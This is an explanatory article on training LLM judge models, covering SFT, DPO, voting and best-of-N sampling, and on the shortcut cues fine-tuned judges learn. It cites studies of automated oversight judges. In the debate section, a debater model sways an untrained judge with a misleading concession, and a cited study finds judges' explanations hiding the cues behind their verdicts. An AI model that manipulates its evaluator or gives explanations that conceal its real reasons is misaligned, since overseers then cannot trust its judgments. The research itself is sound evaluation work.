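# Why supervised fine-tuning gives judge models a weak training signal, and how far self-consistency and best-of-N help

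## How judges are trained by supervised fine-tuning, and what the training set leaves out

A judge model is a language model that grades the answers of other models. In *pointwise judging*, it scores one answer to a question, perhaps from 1 to 5. In *pairwise judging*, it picks the better of two answers. An *item* is a question and the answer or answers to be judged, and the *verdict* is the judge's final decision. Many judges first write a *rationale*, which is the reasoning that leads to the verdict. The rationale and verdict together make a *judgment*.

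Developers often train judges by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They give a model example judgments and adjust it until it reproduces them token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The examples are usually judgments that passed some check for correctness. Critics object that a judge trained only on correct judgments learns too little about wrong and doubtful ones, and so does badly on unfamiliar material. A common proposal is to run the judge several times and take a vote or keep the best attempt. Both the objection and the proposal depend on what the training set contains.

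### What judges are for

The most obvious use of a judge model is evaluation. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words shared by a model's output and a reference text. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey of the field, *From Generation to Judgment*, that these measures perform poorly on open-ended tasks. Human raters do better, but they are slow and expensive. A judge model can compare two chatbots over thousands of questions in an afternoon.

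Developers also use judges to supply the reward when they train other models. In *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had their largest judge, SFR-Judge-70B, score a smaller model's answers on a five-point scale. They then trained the smaller model on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, paired as good and bad examples. The trained model won 42.5% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard benchmark, compared with 40.5% and 39.3% when two conventional reward models, which write no rationale, scored the answers instead.

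Judges used for oversight check for bad behaviour instead of quality. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a study of models that misbehave only under certain triggers, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and answers below a threshold count as misaligned. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) uses four judges to assess whole runs of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. In 96.5% of valid runs, at least three of the four judges agreed on whether the run was misaligned, though judges that agree can still share a mistake.

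*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human raters. Two of the researchers rated 200 responses, 100 that the judge had labelled unsafe and 100 that it had labelled safe, without seeing the labels. The judge matched the human labels on 93%. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were unsafe responses that the judge had labelled safe, so about one in eight of the "safe" labels in the sample was wrong. The same judge had also cleaned the study's training data, so unsafe responses that it missed may have remained there too.

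These overseers are general-purpose models with a prompt. Some developers train their own judge instead, because each call to an overseer costs money and the vendor can change the model without notice.

### Building the training set

Li and colleagues' survey describes SFT as the most common way to train a judge. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (2024) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers collect instructions, responses and evaluations, with the evaluations coming from people or GPT-4. They write a pairwise or pointwise prompt template, then fine-tune a model to produce the evaluation from the filled-in prompt.

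Each evaluation needs a *gold label*, the verdict that counts as correct, which comes from human raters, an answer key or a stronger model. If the judge is meant to explain its verdicts, the evaluation also needs a rationale, but people seldom write these because it takes too long. Wang and colleagues describe the usual solution, which is to sample whole judgments from a stronger "teacher" model, keep the ones whose verdict matches the gold label, and use the teacher's rationale in place of a human one. *Through the Judge's Eyes* similarly uses rejection sampling to reconstruct the reasoning behind bare human labels, then fine-tunes open models on the result.

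Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge, is an early and unusually well-documented example. Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Judge for Evaluating Alignment*, started with public datasets in which people had compared two answers to the same query and recorded a win, a loss or a tie. They sorted the queries into 58 scenarios, such as code generation and planning, and wrote 332 criteria for judging the answers. GPT-4 then compared each pair of answers using the criteria for its scenario.

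The team then discarded every judgment in which GPT-4 disagreed with the human label or that they could not convert to a standard format, and kept at most 100 items per scenario. This left 3,436 pairwise judgments. They added a copy of each with the two answers swapped, so that the judge would not learn to favour whichever came first. During training, they computed the loss only on the judgment, not on the item.

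Auto-J's 960 pointwise items had no human scores to filter against. GPT-4 wrote one critique with the criteria and one without, merged the two, and gave a rating from 1 to 10, which became the gold label. Only 34 of the 960 ratings are 7 or higher, so the judge had very few examples to learn from for scoring good answers.

### The claim and where it comes from

*Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, January 2026), a survey of models that evaluate other models' judgments, criticizes such training sets on the grounds that SFT "often lacks exposure to ambiguous or incorrect answers, limiting generalization". It adds that self-consistency and best-of-N, two ways of using repeated samples, "only partially address this". The survey contains no experiment of its own on the point.

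Later in the survey, Silva and colleagues credit the diagnosis to Trivedi, Gulati and colleagues (2024), in *Self-rationalization improves LLM as a fine-grained judge*, but state it slightly differently. Trivedi and colleagues write that SFT "does not explicitly show the model what constitutes an incorrect response", and that as a result a judge "may struggle with generalization", especially on ambiguous inputs. The survey omits the hedge and lists ambiguity among the things missing from training, rather than as a feature of the inputs on which a judge might later fail. The original passage appears before any results, as motivation for a new training method.

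The phrase "incorrect answers" makes more sense if it means incorrect *judgments*, which the training set lacks. That reading also fits the fix that Trivedi and colleagues go on to propose. The literal reading doesn't fit ordinary judge training, which includes many bad answers. All but 246 of Auto-J's 3,436 pairs contain a losing answer, and GPT-4 gave 554 of the 960 single answers 4 out of 10 or less.

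On repeated sampling, the survey cites only *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022), which introduced self-consistency. The method prompts a model to reason before it answers, samples many outputs instead of taking the single most likely one, then ignores the reasoning and returns the most common final answer. Given sampled answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the output is the answer $a$ for which the count of $a_i = a$ is largest.

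The researchers, all at Google, tested voting on arithmetic, commonsense questions, symbolic puzzles, question answering and inference between sentences. They used four families of models with 20 to 540 billion parameters. With 40 samples per question, voting raised the largest model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. None of the models judged another model's answers, and the researchers didn't fine-tune any of them. The paper is therefore good evidence that voting helps with reasoning problems, but it doesn't directly show what voting does for a fine-tuned judge. It has even less evidence on best-of-N. Its closest test kept the output to which the model assigned the highest probability, and this gained much less than voting did.

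Trivedi and colleagues argue that self-consistency and best-of-N help only partially, because both methods focus on finding the best output and leave open how a judge should learn from bad ones. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't measure how much the methods help.

Self-consistency here always means taking a judge's most common answer, but some papers define it as averaging. Trivedi and colleagues at one point describe it as sampling a judge *n* times and outputting the average score, although their own experiment takes the most common answer. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), another survey, contains nearly the same description. The two methods can give different results. For the scores 2, 2, 2, 5 and 5, the most common score is 2 and the mean is 3.2.

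### Three omissions

"Lacks exposure" refers to three separate problems. They arise at different stages of building the training set, and fixing one may not help with the others.

An SFT set contains no wrong judgments labelled as wrong. If GPT-4 wrote a persuasive case for the worse of two answers, Auto-J's builders discarded it, so the judge never learned that this kind of case is a mistake. Wang and colleagues at Salesforce make the same complaint about SFT in general, that the model learns to mimic correct examples and is shown no incorrect ones.

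The training set underrepresents ambiguous items, on which competent raters disagree or more than one verdict is defensible. A common example is a pair of nearly equal answers. The teacher's verdict will match the human label less often on such a pair than on a clear one, so a filter that keeps only matches removes a disproportionate share of close pairs. The close pairs that remain come with a rationale supporting one side, and the judge learns to sound sure about them.

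Auto-J's figures seem to fit this pattern. Ties make up about 7% of its training pairs (246 of 3,436) but about 27% of its test pairs (373 of 1,392). The filter may not account for the whole difference, because the test set draws 24 pairs from every scenario, and where labelled pairs ran short, the team generated new answers and labelled them by hand.

A fine-tuned judge can also declare too many ties. PandaLM, another early fine-tuned judge, chose the tie option in 479 of 700 judgments in *JudgeBench* (2024), where each pair has one right and one wrong answer.

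The training set leaves out items the teacher judges incorrectly, because they provide no acceptable judgment to copy. These losses are unlikely to be random, because a teacher's errors cluster. In *Judging the Judges* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B caught 98.3% and 96.6% of wrong answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 20% and 40% of a small leftover class of wrong answers, such as replies saying that the model did not know. Both judges also had trouble with under-specified answers. A teacher with this pattern of errors would fill a training set with wrong answers that are easy to catch and add few examples of the harder kinds.

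A hard item, such as a proof with a subtle error, has a right verdict that the teacher misses, whereas a doubtful item, such as a choice between two decent poems, has no right verdict. The filter can't distinguish them because it detects only that two verdicts disagree. Where there is no independent label, as with Auto-J's pointwise items, hard items stay in the training set with the teacher's verdict, which is arguably worse than losing them.

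### What a rejected judgment adds

Whether missing counterexamples do any harm depends on the loss, the quantity that training drives down. Write $x$ for the item and $y$ for the target judgment, with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The SFT loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the next target token after reading the item and the target up to that point. Only the correct judgment appears in the formula. It would be easy to conclude that wrong verdicts go unpunished.

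They don't, at least when the judge writes a bare verdict. Say the correct verdict is "A", and the judge currently gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" 0.4, with nothing left over for other tokens. The model gets these probabilities from two raw scores, or logits, $z_A$ and $z_B$:

$$p(A) = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}}.$$

The gradient of $-\log p(A)$ is $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$ on $z_A$ and $+0.4$ on $z_B$. Training moves against the gradient, so the step raises $z_A$ by 0.4 times the step size and lowers $z_B$ by the same amount, even though "B" never appears in the target. Because there are only two verdicts, labeling "A" as right already implies that "B" is wrong, and a counterexample would repeat that information.

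Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does use counterexamples. It trains on pairs of outputs, a preferred $y^+$ and a rejected $y^-$, and *FairJudge* (2026) contains the version for judgments. There the preferred judgment comes from a stronger teacher and the rejected one from the current judge or a weaker one. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

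Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred judgment gains probability relative to the rejected one.

For a bare verdict, the model starts out identical to its frozen copy, so the bracket is zero and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. The gradient is then $-\beta/2$ on $z_A$ and $+\beta/2$ on $z_B$, or 0.05 in size on each if $\beta$ is 0.1. It has the same direction as the SFT gradient, but the weighting across items differs. SFT's gradient is largest where the judge is most wrong (0.9 in size if "A" has a probability of only 0.1), while DPO's starts out the same size for every item.

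*Learning to Prefer Reliably* (2026) is an example of this case. Its judges choose the better of two descriptions of emotion by outputting a single label. They are trained with SFT and then with DPO, which uses the other label as the rejected output. If the arithmetic above is right, the DPO stage can re-weight the items and change the size of the steps, but it adds no information about which label is wrong. The new negative material is in the items, which include faulty descriptions that the researchers built with four controlled types of error.

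If a 150-token rationale precedes the verdict, the loss has 151 terms, and only one of them is for the verdict. If the judge gives each rationale token a probability of 0.7, the rationale contributes $150 \times 0.357$, or about 53.5, to the loss. A verdict with probability 0.6 contributes 0.51, roughly 1% of the total. The verdict's share is probably even smaller in practice, because after 150 tokens in favour of "A", the verdict "A" is almost certain. Wang and colleagues at Salesforce also worry about this dilution, and devoted 15% of their 680,000 preference pairs to verdicts without rationales. They found that these pairs mattered for accuracy even when the finished judge did write a rationale.

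The larger change is that the judge now reaches its decision somewhere within the rationale, which SFT trains crudely. At each position, SFT pushes down every alternative token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose the target text is "Response 2 is more accurate", and the judge's probabilities for the last word are 0.5 for "accurate", 0.2 for "precise" and 0.1 for "verbose". SFT then pushes down "precise", a harmless synonym, twice as hard as "verbose", which could begin an argument for the other response. The loss has no information about which plausible rationales are wrong. Training also never covers a rationale that already contains a mistake, because each loss term is conditioned on the correct preceding text.

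*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024), which introduces a judge called Con-J, warns that training on good judgments can also make bad ones more likely, because the two share much of their phrasing. It cites related studies suggesting that, during SFT, the negative output might even become more likely than the positive one. The two-logit example can't show this because its two outputs share nothing.

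DPO trains on a chosen and a rejected judgment of the same item. If both open with the same 40 tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both logarithms in the DPO loss and cancel, so the loss depends only on the tokens that follow. To get such pairs, the Con-J researchers sampled eight judgments per item, sorted them into right and wrong by the gold label, and formed up to four pairs.

DPO controls only how much the log-probability of the preferred judgment rises relative to that of the rejected one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.31 if the preferred judgment's log-probability rises by 2 and the rejected one's falls by 8, and it is also 0.31 if they fall by 5 and 15, respectively. Both Con-J and the Salesforce judges therefore add an SFT term on the preferred judgment to keep its probability up. The sorting into right and wrong also uses only the verdict, so a bad rationale that happens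 to reach the right verdict counts as a good example.

This kind of DPO adds counterexamples but not the other material missing from the training set. If every sampled judgment of an item is wrong, the item yields no preference pair, because there is no correct judgment to prefer. On items where the right judgment is doubtful, DPO may do harm by treating a defensible judgment as an error and making it less likely.

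### What repeated sampling could fill in

Self-consistency is applied after the judge is trained, so it adds nothing to the training set. It can correct occasional errors if the judge already reaches the right verdict most often. On hard items, where the judge is wrong more often than right, more votes reinforce the error. Split votes might still help identify doubtful items. Wang and colleagues at Google found on GSM8K that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer closely tracked accuracy, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. But their method assumes that each problem has one correct answer, and a user who keeps only the winning verdict discards the split.

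Best-of-N means sampling N outputs and keeping the one that a scorer ranks highest. The scorer might be a reward model, a second judge or the model's own probabilities. How much the method helps depends on the scorer. On some hard items where the judge mostly produces bad judgments, a scorer that recognises a good one could improve the result when the judge is in use. But this does not train the judge, and a scorer prone to the same errors will choose the same mistakes.

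Rejection sampling draws N judgments of an item, keeps those whose verdict matches the gold label, and trains the judge on them. Trivedi and colleagues also call this "Best-of-N". In their experiment, they use the ground-truth score to select judgments and then run SFT on them, so the "best-of-N" behind the survey's claim is a way to prepare training data and has little to do with choosing among answers at inference time.

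Sampling several judgments per item from the teacher is the most natural way to recover missing hard items. If the teacher judges an item correctly one time in five, a single try will usually lose the item, but ten tries will usually keep it. Some of the recovered judgments will have the right verdict by luck, with a rationale that doesn't support it. The method helps little with doubtful items, since it still keeps only judgments for the side the label happens to favour.

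Rejection sampling also leaves counterexamples out of the training set, even though it generates them. Wang and colleagues at Salesforce sampled 20 judgments per item from their teacher, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used the judgments with the wrong verdict, which rejection sampling would have discarded, as the rejected half of their training pairs.

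## Judges that learned regularities in their labels instead of how to judge

A judge can score well after fine-tuning without having learned to judge. If the better answer in a training set is usually the longer one, a model can lower its loss by preferring long answers, and it will keep scoring well on any test set with the same pattern, including held-out examples from the same data. This is *shortcut learning*, which *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on reward models, defines as relying on correlations that are predictive in training but don't match the intended task. Detecting it requires a test that changes the cue, in this case length, while keeping the right verdict the same.

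Experiments from 2023, 2024 and 2026 tested fine-tuned judges in roughly this way. They are good evidence that SFT on narrow data can produce judges that depend on cues, but much weaker evidence that this happens because the data lacks wrong or ambiguous cases. In one of the experiments, a fine-tuned judge seems to have learned what it was supposed to.

### Four judges on each other's tests

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang et al.) tested four published judges on one another's test sets, with minimal changes to the prompts. JudgeLM and PandaLM compare two answers, Prometheus scores a single answer, and Auto-J does both. The last column gives the correlation between the judge's scores and the gold scores.

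| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | Auto-J's test | Prometheus's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 45.3% | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 40.0% | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 53.6% | 0.61 |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 56.9% | 0.74 |

The largest drops come from a change of format. Prometheus beats GPT-4 at scoring single answers but falls to 24.6% when it has to compare two. Part of this drop comes from trouble with the output format, because Prometheus reached 54.2% when it scored the two answers separately and the researchers compared the scores. It was still 30 points behind GPT-4. The judges transferred better from one pairwise test set to another. On PandaLM's own test, JudgeLM nearly matched PandaLM and Auto-J beat it. GPT-4's lead on JudgeLM's test slightly overstates its ability, since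 GPT-4 wrote the gold labels.

The researchers then tested the fine-tuned judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of answer pairs in which only one answer follows the instruction. In its four adversarial subsets, the wrong answer is the more polished one. The fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these subsets, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Random guessing would give 50%, so the low scores suggest the judges preferred the more polished answer. These judges can also declare ties, which may account for part of the shortfall.

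The judges also did not always adapt when the prompt named a new criterion. On a set of factual questions, Auto-J scored 58.3% when the prompt asked about factuality and 59.6% with its usual prompt. But on SALAD-Bench, a safety benchmark, a safety prompt raised its score from 71.8% to 86.9%. JudgeLM and PandaLM were more rigid and kept to their old output format even when the prompt told them to explain before deciding. The researchers conclude that the judges had lost their general ability to follow instructions, which seems too strong given Auto-J's improvement on SALAD-Bench.

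To find out what the judges had learned, the researchers trained three new models on each judge's data. The first was Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, which wrote its verdict as text. The second was the same model with its text output replaced by a "classification head", a new layer that could only pick a label or give a score. The third was DeBERTa, an older type of text classifier about 20 times smaller.

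The three models scored similarly on JudgeLM's test (82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%) and had similar correlations on Prometheus's test (0.83, 0.85 and 0.84). DeBERTa did much worse than the other two only on Auto-J's test, possibly because many of the items were too long for it.

The fine-tuned judges also made many of the same mistakes. On JudgeLM's test, any two of them matched each other's verdicts with an F1 score of 83 to 85, where 100 is perfect agreement. They matched the gold labels with a score of only 68 to 72, and they matched GPT-4's verdicts with a score of 64 to 65. The models therefore agreed with one another more than with the labels, despite being very different in size and design. This is the main evidence for the researchers' conclusion that a fine-tuned judge is a "task-specific classifier".

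The conclusion is reasonable for these datasets, but the comparison can't show that a large judge understands nothing more than DeBERTa does, because a test DeBERTa can pass is too easy to reveal any further ability. The results from the classification heads also fit poorly with the theory that judges see too few wrong verdicts. A classifier, like a judge that gives a bare verdict, learns which labels are wrong from the right label alone. If seeing too few wrong verdicts were the problem, the classifiers should have learned something different.

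### A judge with no arguments to read

A judge's score can also rise because the judge has learned something about the questions. Ansh Radhakrishnan at Anthropic controlled for this in a 2023 progress update on AI debate, a method in which two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The questions came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension problems about long passages, and were cut down to two choices each. The debater model could read the passage, but the judge saw only the question, the choices and one argument for each choice, with quotations that a program had checked against the passage.

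Radhakrishnan trained the judge on 1,586 questions to output the letter of the correct choice, while the debater learned to write more convincing arguments. He also trained a second, "blind" judge on the same questions and correct letters, but without the arguments. Both judges started from versions of Claude 2, and he tested them on 500 held-out questions at three points in training.

| Training step | Judge with arguments | Blind judge |
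|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge learned nothing that carried over to new questions. Its accuracy started above 50%, presumably because some wrong choices look implausible even without the passage, and stayed there. Radhakrishnan's explanation is that training could only teach it to memorise answers. Training on wrong judgments as well would not have helped, because the items didn't contain the evidence that made one answer right.

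Since the blind judge didn't improve on the held-out questions, the other judge's gain of 4.6 points most likely came from the arguments. If the gain had come from a pattern in the answer choices, such as correct choices in QuALITY being more detailed than wrong ones, the blind judge could have learned the pattern and improved too. The other judge's lead over the blind judge grew from 5.9 to 10.7 points.

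This is evidence in favour of SFT, because the judge trained only on correct verdicts, with no rationales or rejected judgments, and got better at unseen questions. However, every item it saw included a wrong argument. The same model wrote both arguments, so general writing quality was probably a less useful cue than in a dataset where a strong model writes most of the winning answers.

The gain is small, though. An accuracy of about 75% on 500 questions has a standard error of about 1.9 points. If the two measurements were independent, their difference would have a standard error of about 2.7 points, which makes a gain of 4.6 points suggestive at best. Using the same questions both times should reduce the noise somewhat. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites Radhakrishnan's work as failing to show a significant increase in judge accuracy.

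The blind judge also can't rule out cues within the arguments. In early runs with an untrained judge, the debater swayed the judge by opening its case for the wrong answer with a concession that the other choice might look correct "at first glance". Training the judge in parallel solved this problem. But a judge trained on the correct answers could learn to treat such a phrase as a sign of the wrong side, which would raise its accuracy without improving how it reads the evidence. Rewriting all the arguments in one neutral style would help to separate these explanations.

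### A cue that gave away the error

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) has the clearest case of a learned shortcut. Its judges read the log of an AI agent's failed run and identify the step where the agent went wrong. In one run, the agent decides that a book is ready to be put in its place, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. A judge should catch this error by comparing the two steps.

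The logs were 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game, from the Who&When Pro benchmark. Each run has 30 steps and one planted error. Who&When Pro plants the error by adding an instruction to the agent's prompt at one step and then letting the run resume. In the ALFAgent runs, the steps after the error contain no written reasoning. The last step with reasoning is therefore the error in 310 of the 311 runs, and a program could find it without interpreting the text.

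Xu and Gao fine-tuned two open models on these labels, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, each with two random seeds. They split the data by task, so no model was tested on a task it had trained on. Every fine-tuned judge found the error in 310 or 311 of the 311 runs. Xu and Gao then had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, fill the empty reasoning fields after the error with plausible sentences about the task, leaving the error where it was.

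| Judge | Original logs | Reasoning continues after the error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untuned | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 100.0%, 99.7% | 2.3%, 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, untuned | 51.4% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (two runs) | 99.7%, 99.7% | 64.0%, 68.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 48.2% |

The fine-tuned judges lost between 31 and 99 points. The untuned 8B model lost only 4.5 points and the two commercial models lost at most 9, so the added text probably doesn't explain most of the fine-tuned judges' losses. Xu and Gao also built a simple word-based classifier, which lost 9 points. It reads one step at a time, so it can't detect where the reasoning stops.

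Xu and Gao also tested whether the position of the extra text mattered. Adding a bland sentence saying that the run continues to every empty reasoning field after the error lowered the fine-tuned judges' scores by between 1.3 and 59.2 points. Putting the same sentence in the steps before the error did not lower the scores of the two judges they tested, and neither did rewording the reasoning at the error step. The contrast between adding text before and after the error rests mostly on the 1.5B model, which lost 59.2 points when the text came after the error, while the 8B model lost only 1.3.

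Accuracy clearly depended on where the reasoning stopped, but the judges had not simply learned to choose the last step with reasoning. If they had, their answers would have moved to step 30 once the reasoning ran to the end, but at most 26 of 310 did. The lost answers mostly landed late in the run, often on step 29 for the smaller model.

On the altered logs, the 8B model still scored 17 to 22 points higher than the untuned version. It may have learned something real about errors, but another cue in the logs could also explain the gain. The word-based classifier, which can't compare steps, found all 311 errors in the original logs by relying on common words such as "already" and "now". Xu and Gao could not tell whether the planted errors carry traces of how the builders made them or just state the mistake plainly.

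Data with natural errors gives some reason to suspect that planted errors leave traces a classifier can learn. On AFTraj, another benchmark in the audit, a classifier trained on Qwen3-8B's internal activity found 77.8% of planted errors and 30.9% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, with no training on the benchmark, found 48.1% and 54.5%. The type of task may explain part of the difference, because all the coding failures are planted and most agent failures are natural. Among agent failures alone, the classifier's gap shrank from 46.9 points to 8.5, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 68.

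### Would another training method have learned the same cue?

Rejected verdicts would probably add little again, at least on the ALFAgent data, because the judges there output only a step number. The word-based classifier had explicit negative examples, since its training labels marked all the other steps as not the error, and it still scored perfectly without comparing any steps.

Ambiguity doesn't explain the result either. Who&When Pro uses errors inserted at known locations. The blind judge's questions also seem fairly clear-cut, since a second reader with unlimited time agreed with the question writer on every answer.

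A short calculation shows how little reason the ALFAgent judges had to learn anything else. Suppose a cue points to the right step in a share $q$ of the training runs, and a judge knows only the cue. The best it can do is give the cued step a probability of $q$ and spread the rest evenly over the other 29 steps. Its average SFT loss is then

$$L(q) = -q\log q - (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{29}.$$

Guessing among 30 steps gives a loss of 3.40. With $q = 310/311$, the cue alone reduces the loss to 0.03, which leaves almost nothing to gain from comparing steps. With $q = 0.8$, the cue alone reduces it to 1.17, so the judge still has about a third of the original loss to reduce by other means.

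The same problem arises in reinforcement learning (RL), where a judge samples its own judgments and receives a reward for correct verdicts. A judge that always followed the ALFAgent cue would receive 0.997 points per run, while one as accurate as GPT-4.1 would receive 0.588. DPO on right and wrong verdicts has the same weakness, because the cue separates them almost perfectly. A judge might take longer to start using the cue under RL, which can only reinforce behaviour that the model already tries, but the reward would then strongly reinforce its use.

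Other kinds of training do produce such shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used RL to train agents to call tools such as a search engine, and the agents learned to call a tool when the prompt contained a superficial cue. The effect grew with the correlation between cue and task, and largely disappeared when that correlation was below about 80%. The threshold may not apply to judges, since their task is different. *DynaCF* lists length, formatting and confident wording among the cues that reward models pick up, even though these models train on preferred and rejected answers together.

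Some models rely on irrelevant cues even without being trained as judges. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested six general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, by attaching irrelevant metadata to otherwise unchanged answers. The metadata influenced the models' verdicts, but their explanations did not acknowledge it. The fine-tuned judges' preference for polished answers on LLMBar may likewise have come partly from the models they were fine-tuned from.

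A judge can pick the right answer and still justify it badly. *R-Align* (2026) measured how often this happens, using Gemini-3-Pro to check rationales against reference judgments. Across three benchmarks, the rate ranged from 36.7% to 62.4% for RRM-32B and from 20.1% to 40.0% for Qwen3-14B. Any method that rewards only the verdict would count these judgments as successes.

The training method still makes some difference. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares SFT and RL fairly directly, because it used the same planted errors for both. The models read conversations among several AI agents and named the agents at fault and the types of error. The RL reward gave partial credit and deducted points for false accusations.

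With Qwen2.5-14B, SFT raised the score for naming the right agents from 35.8 to 76.5 on the researchers' own test, while RL raised it only to 49.7. On Who&When, an outside benchmark with human annotations, RL did better, raising the score from 49.9 to 54.4, while SFT raised it to 51.1. Two other models showed the same reversal. However, SFT did better than RL at naming the type of error on Who&When, although both scores were poor (9.9 and 4.2 for the 14B model).

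Performance on the outside benchmark peaked after two passes through the SFT data and then fell, while scores on Kong and colleagues' own test kept rising. They suggest that the model had begun to fit the style of the synthetic data. Their scoring is also lenient. In Xu and Gao's audit of the *Aegis* data, a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2 on the same kind of measure, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0. When an answer had to name exactly the right set of agents, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

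Researchers outside judging have also become more sceptical of the idea that SFT memorises while RL generalises. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that comparisons often fail to separate the effect of the training method from differences in data quality, optimisation and the strength of the starting model. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, trace much of SFT's apparent failure to generalise to fixed prompts. Varying the prompts during training gave strong results on new instructions, and adding worked reasoning let SFT match or beat RL on their benchmarks. Neither study trained judges, but a fixed prompt could well have contributed to the rigidity of JudgeLM and PandaLM.

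### Adding items that break the cue

The most direct remedy for a judge's reliance on a cue is to add training items on which that cue points to the wrong verdict. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) tried this using SFT in *OffsetBias*. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 268,000 human preference items, and another on the same data plus 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer looked more appealing but contained a serious error.

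For some of these pairs, the researchers had GPT-4 write a polished answer to a slightly different question and paired it with a plainer answer to the real one. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate fault, such as a false fact or a missing part. The researchers then removed the pairs that both GPT-3.5 and their first judge got right.

On LLMBar's four adversarial subsets, the untuned model averaged 44.8%. Ordinary SFT on the preference data raised this to 63.7%, already far above the older judges. Adding the extra pairs, which made up only about 3% of the training set, raised it to 76.3%. Agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chatbot comparisons, rose from 73.7% to 77.9%.

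This supports part of the original criticism of SFT. Ordinary training sets have plenty of losing answers but seem to have too few that look better than the winners. The judge can learn from such answers by training only on correct judgments of them.

Some of the LLMBar gain probably comes from similarity between the training and test data, because LLMBar uses nearly the same method to make off-topic pairs for one of its subsets. When Park and colleagues left out their off-topic pairs, overall accuracy on LLMBar fell from 81.4% to 67.2%, while accuracy on the other two benchmarks barely changed. Leaving out the pairs with deliberate faults lowered accuracy by 3 to 5 points on all three benchmarks, which is better evidence of a general improvement.

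The added pairs could also teach a new shortcut. GPT-4 wrote most of their losing answers, so a judge could do well on them by rejecting answers written in GPT-4's style. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their data introduces a bias in the opposite direction, and they recommend it only as a supplement to other preference data.

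## Judging newer models and unseen questions: a controlled test

A developer who trains a judge this year will probably use it on next year's models, whose answers it has never seen. The cross-tests of JudgeLM, PandaLM and the other early judges changed the task, the format and the source of the answers at once, so they can't show how much new answers alone would reduce a judge's accuracy. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) isolated that effect in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* by treating each item as a draw from two distributions, one of questions and one of responses, and shifting one at a time. They also trained each judge with SFT, with DPO and with both, so the study is a fairly direct test of whether training on wrong judgments as well as right ones helps a judge generalise.

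### Weak and strong generators

The questions come from two datasets with answer keys. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Nine open models, called generators, each wrote 20 answers per question. Singh and colleagues measured a generator's strength by its pass@1, the chance that one randomly chosen answer is correct. On DeepScaleR, four weak generators scored between 0.17 and 0.26, and five strong ones scored between 0.42 and 0.50. The generators split into the same two groups on MMLU-Pro.

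The weak generators stand in for older models and the strong ones for newer models. Strength matches release date only loosely, since the weak Ministral-8B came out in October 2024, a month after the strong Qwen2.5 models. The results therefore reflect the generators' strength more than their age.

Each item pairs a correct and an incorrect answer by the same generator, so a judge can't succeed by learning which model writes better. GPT-4o, the teacher, wrote several judgments of each item. The researchers kept only items with at least one right and one wrong judgment, so all three methods trained on the same items. The combined method gave the SFT and DPO losses equal weight. Each DeepScaleR set has about 70,000 items and each MMLU-Pro set about 10,000, and the weak and strong sets share their questions.

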